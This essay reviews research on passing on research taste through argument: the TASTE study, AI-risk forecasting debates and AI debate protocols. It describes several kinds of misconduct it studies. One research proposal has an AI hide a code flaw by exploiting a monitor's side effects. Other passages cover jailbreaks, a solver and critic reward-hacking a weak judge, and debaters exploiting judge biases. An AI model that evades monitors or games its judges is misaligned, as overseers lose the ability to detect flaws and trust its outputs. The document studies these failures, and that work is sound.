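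Dissent can also be dishonest. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticises the philosopher Miriam Solomon for praising dissent while overlooking how people have used it as a political tool, for example to dispute the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

### Counting the rejected work

Studies of rejected science usually leave out rejected work that never succeeded. Juan Miguel Campanario, for example, collected cases in which journals turned down work that later won a Nobel Prize, but such a list can't show what share of rejected work is good.

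Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero came closer in 2015. They obtained records of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including rejected ones, and followed the 808 that were eventually published. The journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review. But papers that editors rejected without review generally received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and papers with lower reviewer scores generally received fewer citations than those with higher scores.

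The 14 rejections are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they appear. Leading medical journals accept very few papers, and a journal that accepted 7% of submissions at random would reject all 14 of the best more than a third of the time (0.93¹⁴ ≈ 0.36). The editors and reviewers seem to have had some skill at judging ordinary papers, but the study doesn't show whether they could recognise exceptional ones.

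Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, and rejection may have changed how often people cited a paper. A manuscript is much smaller than a research direction, and the work in it is already done. A similar count for directions would have to include those researchers dropped after a discouraging conversation, and most of these left no record.

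## AI safety researchers arguing over research proposals

When someone is talked out of a research project, the conversation is rarely recorded. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had AI safety researchers argue about proposals in pairs, and recorded what they said and whether they changed their scores. Researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time before discussion and, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about, 68% of the time afterwards. This headline result suggests that argument can pass on research taste, but the full results are much less encouraging.

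### Ten minutes per proposal

Baig and colleagues wanted realistic proposals, so they started from 93 that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which newcomers spend four months on an AI safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals and wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 135 AI-written proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

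One proposal concerns an AI system that tries to hide a flaw in code while a second program monitors it. The system might notice side effects of the monitoring, such as delays, and use them to avoid detection. Researchers would count successful attacks under three conditions: the system knows how the monitor works, it has also seen records of its own earlier sessions, or it knows the monitor's exact settings. If even the exact settings don't help, the side effects don't matter for this kind of attack. An outsider can follow that logic but would find it harder to judge whether the answer is worth four months of two people's time.

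The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them read the proposals, scored each one from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for reading and four for discussion.

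Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. This is a good test because partners might converge out of politeness, but that can't make two pairs who talked separately reach the same conclusion.

### What changed after discussion

The agreement rates were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
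|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The bottom row fell slightly, when it should have risen if argument generally passed on taste, and both figures are close to chance. The increase from 53% to 68% reflects two changes made at once, holding a discussion and discarding every judgement that wasn't strongly confident.

Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% of 70 comparisons to 68% of 58. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

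√(0.59 × 0.41 / 70 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 58) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the nine-point gain. The comparisons are not independent either, since they involve the same ten people and overlapping sets of proposals.

The number of agreements fell slightly, from about 41 to about 39, while the number of disagreements fell from about 29 to about 19. Perhaps the discussions mainly made researchers less sure of opinions that other people wouldn't share. That would be useful, since confidence alone is a poor guide to accuracy, but doubting an opinion doesn't necessarily lead a researcher to a better one.

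One researcher made 30 of the 58 strongly confident comparisons after discussion, with an agreement rate only slightly higher than on all their solo judgements (62% against 59%). Six others made between two and eight each. All seven had higher agreement rates on these comparisons than on their solo judgements, which would be unlikely if discussion and confidence together made no difference.

Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers could have got the same benefit by averaging their scores with their partner's, without talking. Averaging gave 57% agreement, so they conclude that discussion adds something. However, the 57% covers judgements that researchers were strongly confident in before discussion, while the 68% covers those they were strongly confident in afterwards, when they had had a chance to lower their confidence. A fairer comparison would apply both procedures to the same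 judgements.

Other groups, like these ten people, have shown low agreement about research proposals. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of AI-written research ideas, human judges' agreement on the better of two proposals was 0.238, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, which they had picked as the best of 40, in a real selection meeting without revealing where they came from. Of the 74 proposals at the meeting, one of theirs came 37th and the other came last.

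Agreement between pairs also doesn't show that their judgements were right. Nobody carried out the projects, so two pairs may have agreed only because they favoured the same fashionable ideas. Better judgement could even reduce agreement, if one pair noticed a fatal flaw that the other missed.

### What the researchers disagreed about

The transcripts help explain why talking had so little effect. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and assign each one a main cause. The last column below is a rough guess at what could settle each kind of disagreement.

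| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system will behave | 23% | An experiment, or time |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Possibly nothing |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Seeing the earlier paper |
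| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| Unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

Misreadings, confusing text, unclear instructions and missed literature account for 37% of the disagreements. Discussion is good at fixing all of these. If they also caused 37% of the disagreements between the two pairs, and discussion removed every one, agreement should have risen from 53% to about 70% across all levels of confidence.

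The four-minute conversations did not increase agreement. They may have been too short to clear up the misunderstandings, or each may have cleared up some and introduced new differences. If one pair discusses whether a project is too expensive and the other discusses whether somebody has already done it, their judgments can move further apart even if both pairs think harder.

Disagreements about expectations and weights account for another 44%. In one conversation, two researchers compared proposals about *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safety training. One preferred to check directly whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model's behaviour, because this was the simplest first step. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal, citing evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. The two understood each other. The first researcher eventually gave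 both proposals a 3, but they kept their original order of preference.

Both researchers in that exchange put their reasons into words a newcomer could follow, but neither could show how much originality to give up for a simple first step. They may have learned to weigh the two from experience they couldn't convey in four minutes, or they may just want different things from research.

### Models as judges

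Baig and colleagues used the clearest judgements to build a test for AI models. They chose 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other after discussion. Scores from the other pair of researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. This estimate is fairly uncertain. It drops to 70% without the four proposals that appear most often, while Baig and colleagues get 83% from the 50 pairs of proposals in which a single outside researcher had scored both. Two researchers supplied the answers for 65 of the 92 pairs, so the test largely measures how well a model predicts their taste.

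The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. Most did no better than guessing. Each score could be off by about ten points because there were so few pairs. The newest of the 19 models came out in July 2026.

The gap between 60% and 77% exaggerates how far behind the models were, because only the researchers had talked to a partner. When a reader raised this, Baig and colleagues replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader pointed out that neither the people nor the models had spent enough effort on the proposals to form a considered opinion.

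The models can also be used to test whether written guidance can convey taste. Some versions of the test included the rubric that the researchers had received, which defined each score and contained instructions to mark down work that added nothing to published papers and to ignore details that were easy to fix. Other versions included examples of the researchers' scores and comments on different proposals.

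| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped most of the models tested, which suggests that a page of instructions conveys something useful. Examples helped some models and hurt others. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that examples often led the models to adopt shallow rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. One model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and then counted which kinds of project that person had rewarded. A model that learns taste this way can predict a committee's verdicts without learning what makes a project good.

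The written explanations did reveal one influence on the models' verdicts. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, although the rubric said to judge the ideas themselves. To test whether this affected the verdicts, Baig and colleagues hid the question. Five models' accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but the result suggests that the models' stated reason did affect their verdicts and made them less accurate.

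Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel, then compared the answers with the models' overall preferences and the researchers' choices.

| Criterion | Correlation with the model's own preference | Correlation with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
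| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models preferred proposals they rated as important, but those ratings were almost unrelated to the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to choose proposals that the models rated as novel, so the models could apparently recognise a feature that mattered to the researchers, but novelty barely affected the models' own preferences.

A yes-or-no predictor that correlates 0.4 with evenly split answers is right about 70% of the time. A model that always picked the more novel proposal might therefore have beaten every model in the main test. Someone would have to test this on new proposals, because the pattern was found in the same 92 pairs. If it held up, a good part of these researchers' taste could be described as a preference for ideas that people haven't tried. That preference could still be mistaken. Perhaps the models judged importance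 well and the researchers gave it too little weight.

Models also struggle with the narrower question of whether an experiment could test its hypothesis at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and removed the results. It labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on reviewers' scores for the full paper. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the proposals and had to justify their verdicts in detail. On average, they approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones.

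Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 20%, but approval of sound ones fell to 36%. The average of the models' accuracy on sound proposals and on unsound ones was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones. On average, the strict instructions made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling good designs from bad. Six of the twelve models improved, including Claude Opus 4.6 (from 63% to 69%), while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal. A detailed justification from a model this sensitive to its instructions is weak evidence that a proposal is sound, since one sentence in the instructions could have produced an equally detailed justification for the opposite verdict.

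### Answers that someone can demonstrate

The bat-and-ball puzzle went very differently, since one person with the right answer could usually convince a whole group. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained such differences by distinguishing tasks whose answers somebody can demonstrate from tasks of judgement, such as deciding which of two paintings is better. On a task of judgement, groups tend to go along with the majority. In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for a demonstrable answer:

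1. The group shares a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, for settling the question.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer.
3. Members who can't find the answer know enough to recognise it when somebody explains it.
4. The member with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

Misreading a proposal meets all four conditions. The partner points to the relevant sentence, and that settles the disagreement. A missed paper is nearly as simple to resolve if someone in the conversation knows about it.

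Disagreements that come from different expectations fail the second condition. If two researchers disagree about whether a lie detector trained on one language model will work on another, neither has the information to prove their answer. They could get some by running a small experiment, which would give this part of the dispute a demonstrable answer. Disagreements that come from weighing novelty and tractability differently fail the first condition, because the researchers have no shared rule for trading one against the other, and an experiment wouldn't supply one.

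In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of research proposals by people and AI, AI judges came closest to human reviewers on detail and clarity, and were further away on novelty and feasibility. A reader can point to a missing detail on the page more easily than to a lack of feasibility. Individual reviewers' rankings also matched the human panel's more closely than the AI judges' rankings did, even where the AI judges' scores were close to the panel's.

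With only ten minutes per proposal, almost nothing probably met the fourth condition. With more time, researchers could have looked up papers, explained where their expectations came from and worked through past cases. The Fellows Program's mentors presumably talk for longer before committing two people to a project for four months.

### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a far longer attempt to settle a different dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Half were sceptics, mostly *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting world events over a year or two). The other half were worried about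 AI and included AI safety researchers.

Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

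The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring. Only one of the six mentioned anything like a new argument, which concerned how often other species have died out since humans appeared.

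The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and events would settle most of them by 2030. One of the best was whether an AI system would be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid getting shut down. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap to 21.5 points.

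Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much of this comes from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" and how much from explicit reasoning.

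But the researchers stated these worldviews in a few sentences, and both sides could probably agree with most of those sentences. As with the jailbreak proposals, people could state the considerations but couldn't show how much weight each deserved. The weights may come from tacit knowledge, but persistent disagreement doesn't prove that they do.

In a forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is because people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no result will soon show that they were wrong. Choices between research directions have the same problem because their results come so late.

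The 2023 project was also a hard test of argument because the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, some of whom had held their views for years. People who work with an opponent on a scientific question report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scholars, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. These scholars may have overstated their own open-mindedness, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues measured the change in people's estimates. Still, joint experiments can supply the missing information that Laughlin's second condition requires, which eight weeks of discussion could not do.

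### Homework exercises

In September 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long online chat about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it "really actually quite extremely difficult" in the first conversation. They began with the difference between deep and shallow ways of solving problems. By the second conversation, they were discussing the intuitions behind *utility functions*, and Yudkowsky doubted that argument could convey what he knew.

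A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were trying to make that number as high as possible. In a standard argument for consistency, somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. They will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. They end up with the fruit they started with and three pennies less, and a trader could repeat the swaps.

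Anyone can check that argument. Yudkowsky thought that following it was not enough to acquire the concept as he understood it. He thought people would also need homework exercises, which he didn't know how to prescribe. One possibility was to look at many agents whose choices seemed inconsistent and work out how to take money from each one. Ngo wanted to know what the theory had successfully predicted in advance.

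Both positions are reasonable. Exercises do teach people concepts they could not get from a definition, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles seem to have learned something without any explanation. But anyone who loses an argument can say that the opponent hasn't done the homework. A record of correct predictions would have let Ngo trust the intuition without sharing it.

Other people could at least follow the dispute. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) starts from Rohin Shah's summary of the exchange. Shah later revised the summary and published it in a newsletter.

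Yudkowsky's claim could be tested if someone wrote the exercises. One group would do them, a second would spend the same time reading the arguments, and both would then predict how new AI systems behave in situations the exercises didn't cover. If the first group predicted better, it would have learned something the arguments didn't convey. Agreeing with Yudkowsky more often would not be enough, because exercises can pass on an expert's mistakes as well as his insight.

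## AI debate applied to a choice between research directions

Yudkowsky wanted Ngo to acquire a concept, and doubted that argument alone could pass it on. AI debate requires less of its judge, who only has to answer the small questions that come up while two AI systems argue about a research direction, and doesn't have to learn how to choose one.

### A judge who gives no reasons

To study debate mathematically, computer scientists treat human judgement as an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions with a yes or a no and gives no reasons. A debater might ask it whether one sentence in a contract is acceptable. The mathematics doesn't depend on how the oracle reaches its answers.

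This leaves room for tacit knowledge at the last step. Someone who can see that two experiments share a weakness, but can't say how they see it, can still serve as the oracle. The debaters must make explicit how the large question breaks down into the small ones. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) acknowledge as a limitation that debaters must be able to write out their reasoning, at whatever length, in a form that people could have judged by careful analysis.

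The same paper explains why two debaters are better than one. The theorem IP = PSPACE means, roughly, that a fast checker can verify the answers of a single enormously powerful machine by questioning it. The theorem fails when the answers depend on an oracle, such as human judgment. Fast checking becomes possible again if two machines compete to convince the checker. Under suitable assumptions, the checker then needs only a fixed number of human answers, however long the reasoning is.

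### Breaking up "fund A over B"

Take the team choosing how to improve its biomedical question-answering system. Direction A is to add scientists' tools, such as following citations, and direction B is to let human experts steer the search. A debater who favours A might offer five subclaims:

1. Most of the system's wrong answers rely on poor sources.
2. The tools would have found better sources in most of those cases.
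3. The team can build the tools in six months.
4. Experts cost too much for B to handle many questions.
5. Nobody else is about to release similar tools.

In *recursive debate*, the opponent picks the subclaim that looks weakest, and the first debater has to break that subclaim into smaller ones. Suppose the opponent attacks the first subclaim. The first debater replies that 70 of 100 wrong answers cite a retracted or outdated paper, and the opponent picks one of those 70 and says the paper it cites is sound. The judge decides the debate by looking up that paper.

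If each claim splits into five subclaims, through four levels, checking everything would mean answering 625 small questions, but in a debate the judge answers only one. That can be enough because a debater who lies anywhere risks having the opponent trace the lie to something the judge can check. One debate is weak evidence about who is right, much as one game of Go is weak evidence about who plays better, but training uses many debates.

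### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described a serious problem with this method in 2020. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which, picks a range that probably contains no factor, and loses.

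A supervisor who senses that a project will fail but can't say where it goes wrong is in much the same position, and would lose a recursive debate as a result.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person answers the last small question. The prover gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the rules include a check that the estimator's probabilities at one level fit those at the next.

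In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimator is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

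An estimator can therefore win just by doubting claims to the right degree, without giving reasons. This suits a supervisor's hunch better than having to justify it would, provided the hunch is accurate enough to express as a set of probabilities.

The paper proves that an honest prover can win if it can break the claim into subclaims that it can answer and if the argument is *stable*, meaning that it isn't too sensitive to any small number of them. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with effort comparable to the prover's, whether or not the argument is stable. The first version, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed in a corrected version released in July 2026.

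### How many subclaims can be wrong

The stability condition limits how fast errors can spread. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is stable to degree ρ if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε and however the errors are related to one another. If all five subclaims in the case for A are true and the case needs every one of them, ρ is 5. If any three are enough, somebody would have to overturn three at once to change the conclusion, and ρ is only 5/3.

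Suppose the subclaims are independent and each is 90% likely. A case that needs all five holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If any three are enough, the probability is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.99

Subclaims about research are rarely independent, though. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all seem to show an AI system is safe but share one doubtful assumption. If that assumption is wrong, all ten fail. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate don't handle such correlations well. The table gives the probability that the case for A holds, both for independent subclaims and for the most damaging pattern of errors.

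| | Each subclaim 90% likely | Each subclaim 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| All five needed, independent | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| All five needed, worst pattern | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Any three enough, independent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Any three enough, worst pattern | 0.83 | 0.67 |

If the case needs all five subclaims, failures do the most harm when they never coincide, because each one then does separate damage. If any three subclaims are enough, the worst pattern is for failures to come exactly three at a time. Stability limits the harm either way, but it doesn't show how correlated the subclaims are.

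An expert's overall impression usually resembles the case where any three are enough. The neonatal nurses looked for several signs together. Dawes's predictions of students' success remained good when he gave every fact equal weight, so the exact weights can't have mattered much. But a feeling that a project will fail may come from a single fatal flaw, such as different people writing the honest and dishonest examples for a lie detector.

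Experts may also give an argument that is weaker than their real grounds for favouring a direction. When asked to explain their choice, they often describe a chain of steps that must all succeed, even if their confidence came from a dozen loosely related signs. If each of five steps is 80% likely, a judge should give the chain only about a one in three chance.

A debater could present the signs themselves, but only a few at a time. In prover-estimator debate, the proven upper bound on the estimator's effort grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim at a step. A debater with thirty weak signs would first have to sort them into a few groups, and doing that well may take the skill the argument was supposed to make explicit.

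*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the test for fragile arguments part of the debate. The opponent can either attack a subclaim or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. For example, if a debater says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one misdescribed paper would overturn the majority, so the opponent wins by pointing this out. If the debater says that two thirds of the papers support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misdescribed for there to be no majority. In that case, an opponent who checks one of the supposedly favourable papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie.

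If any three of the five subclaims in the case for A are enough to support it, a false argument must contain at least three false subclaims, so checking one at random would catch an error at least 60% of the time. If all five are needed, only one may be false, and the chance may be as low as 20%. Over three levels of debate, those chances fall to about 22% and 0.8%.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. A better method would have to use information about how people reach their answers, which might include their reasons.

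### What becomes of an expert's judgement

Debate works as its inventors hoped when an expert's taste breaks down into questions that the judge can answer. For the lie detector, the judge only has to look up who wrote the examples.

Debate sometimes narrows the choice to smaller questions that still need an expert. Suppose it ends by asking whether the lie detector shares the feature that made an earlier project fail. A non-specialist would be guessing. The team could ask a specialist, which would take less of the specialist's time than judging the whole choice, but the team would still have to trust the answer. This is still an improvement, because such small questions may come up often enough for someone to build a track record on them, which hardly anyone can do with whole research directions. However, specialists may disagree even about the small questions, as the researchers in *TASTE*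 often did after their short discussions.

An expert's judgement may also be sound even if it can't be broken down into separate arguments. In a 2025 outline of how debate might help make AI safe, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that people may be able to know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that AI systems may struggle to turn such knowledge into step-by-step arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a related danger, in which the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge and the debate ends in stalemate.

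Prover-estimator debate is designed to reject a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable version of it. UK AISI considers this safe because the system gives no answer instead of a wrong one. But when a team has to spend its budget, no answer on direction A may mean that the money goes to direction B. A team that relied on debate for years would come to favour directions whose merits are easy to break into parts, whether or not those were the best ones.

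UK AISI wants AI systems to help developers prioritise research directions, but its outline excludes questions that involve value judgements. Many choices between directions involve both factual questions and value judgements. Two researchers may agree on all five subclaims and still disagree about whether A is original enough to be worth the money.

Debaters can also make a false claim convincing by splitting it into subclaims that use the same term in different senses. In the case for A, "better sources" might mean more recent papers in the first subclaim and more reliable ones in the second. A judge who saw only one subclaim wouldn't notice the change. UK AISI says that prover-estimator debate doesn't catch this, but that versions that let debaters cross-examine each other do.

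### Experiments with human and AI judges

Recent experiments mostly compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after questioning one or two AI advisers over three rounds.

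*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people on less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the subject. They also had AI models judge the debates. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the debates. The AI judges in the table were given no particular beliefs beforehand.

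| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| People, unfamiliar technologies | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar technologies | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar technologies | 85% → 90% | not reported |

Debate helped people in both experiments. Its advantage over consultancy was clearest when the adviser was wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, when a lone adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had initially been right, the judge gave in about half the time.

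The debate group's gain on unfamiliar technologies, from 41% to 58% correct, is less impressive than it looks. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing again would have moved the group towards 50%, and its final score was only eight points above chance. The group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group.

The AI judges' results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debate could be due to chance, but a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that these models already knew many of the facts. If so, debate might not help much in choosing between research directions, because neither debater knows how they will turn out.

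*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives a good example of what the judge needs. An AI model wrote a program to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected a total only if it was smaller than n. A judge working alone tried the sample cases and accepted the program. A critic then pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, so a tree of three points can't have a total of 3. The judge checked this small case and changed its verdict.

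In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge could have checked this, but instead rejected the objection by citing a line of code for handling zero that the program didn't contain.

In the three pairings where debate helped, it raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues advise anyone using debate on a new kind of question to first check, on a sample with known answers, whether the critic judges better than the judge. They would like to use debate on research proposals eventually, but say their results don't yet show it would work there.

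That test is hard to run on research directions because the right choice is rarely known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training cutoff, or questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for anyone else. Both would test something closer to research taste than COVID-19 claims do.

### Ranking hypotheses by simulated debate

Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues described in 2025, already uses a form of debate to choose among scientific ideas. One group of AI agents proposes hypotheses, and another agent compares them two at a time. It stages a discussion of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single, shorter comparison for the rest. Each hypothesis has an *Elo rating*, as chess players do, which rises with a win and falls with a loss. A hypothesis rated D points above its rival should win with probability

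1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

To check the ratings, the researchers gave the system difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Laboratory tests also supported some of its suggestions for using existing drugs against leukaemia, although human experts had helped choose which ones to test.

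The co-scientist uses the same underlying model to argue both sides and pick the winner, whereas the debate that Irving and his colleagues proposed has a weaker judge who must understand the argument. A high rating from the co-scientist could therefore reflect the model's own tastes. The co-scientist also ranks hypotheses that a laboratory can often test within months, while the case for a research direction includes claims about what will matter in several years.

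Some of those claims are conceptual, and no experiment will settle them. Researchers can compare a judge's verdicts on these claims with the ratings in a dataset of conceptual arguments that Cooper and colleagues published in 2026, but the raters may be wrong, as with *TASTE*.

### Rewarding a judge's approval

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is sceptical of any method that trains AI systems to win a judge's approval. He puts debate in the same category as peer review. Both can work in a field like mathematics, where progress is easy to check, but even there researchers can exaggerate how interesting or important a result is. In other sciences, he blames the pressure to please reviewers for the many published findings that later failed to hold up. He thinks most good research comes from people who care about a problem and share what they find in good faith.

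His point about importance is a particular problem for research taste. A computer can check every line of a proof, but the claim that the theorem was worth proving still depends on somebody's approval.

Supporters of debate reply that an opponent makes it harder to win approval dishonestly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides the best evidence for this so far. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The solver soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against the solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers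 directly.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting objections to 150 words. They say that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. They also say that the limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle point, which is a problem for debates about research directions because the objections are often subtle.

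UK AISI worries more about a judge's systematic errors, which debaters can learn to exploit, than about random ones, which should cancel out over many debates. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues similarly warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's biases can lead to systematic errors when they supervise AI systems. Among other remedies, UK AISI proposes letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. In debates about research directions, this might exclude the most important questions, such as whether a fashionable topic deserves more money.

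The Google DeepMind researchers could tell that their judge was failing because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. A team that trained AI systems to argue about research directions would have no such answers to check its judge against, so it could not detect a failure this way.

Hubinger would prefer to reward AI systems for accurate forecasts, and for ideas that change those forecasts. An AI system arguing for A would then be rewarded if it changed the prediction of a forecaster with a good record, well before the results came in. But few forecasters have such a record on research directions.
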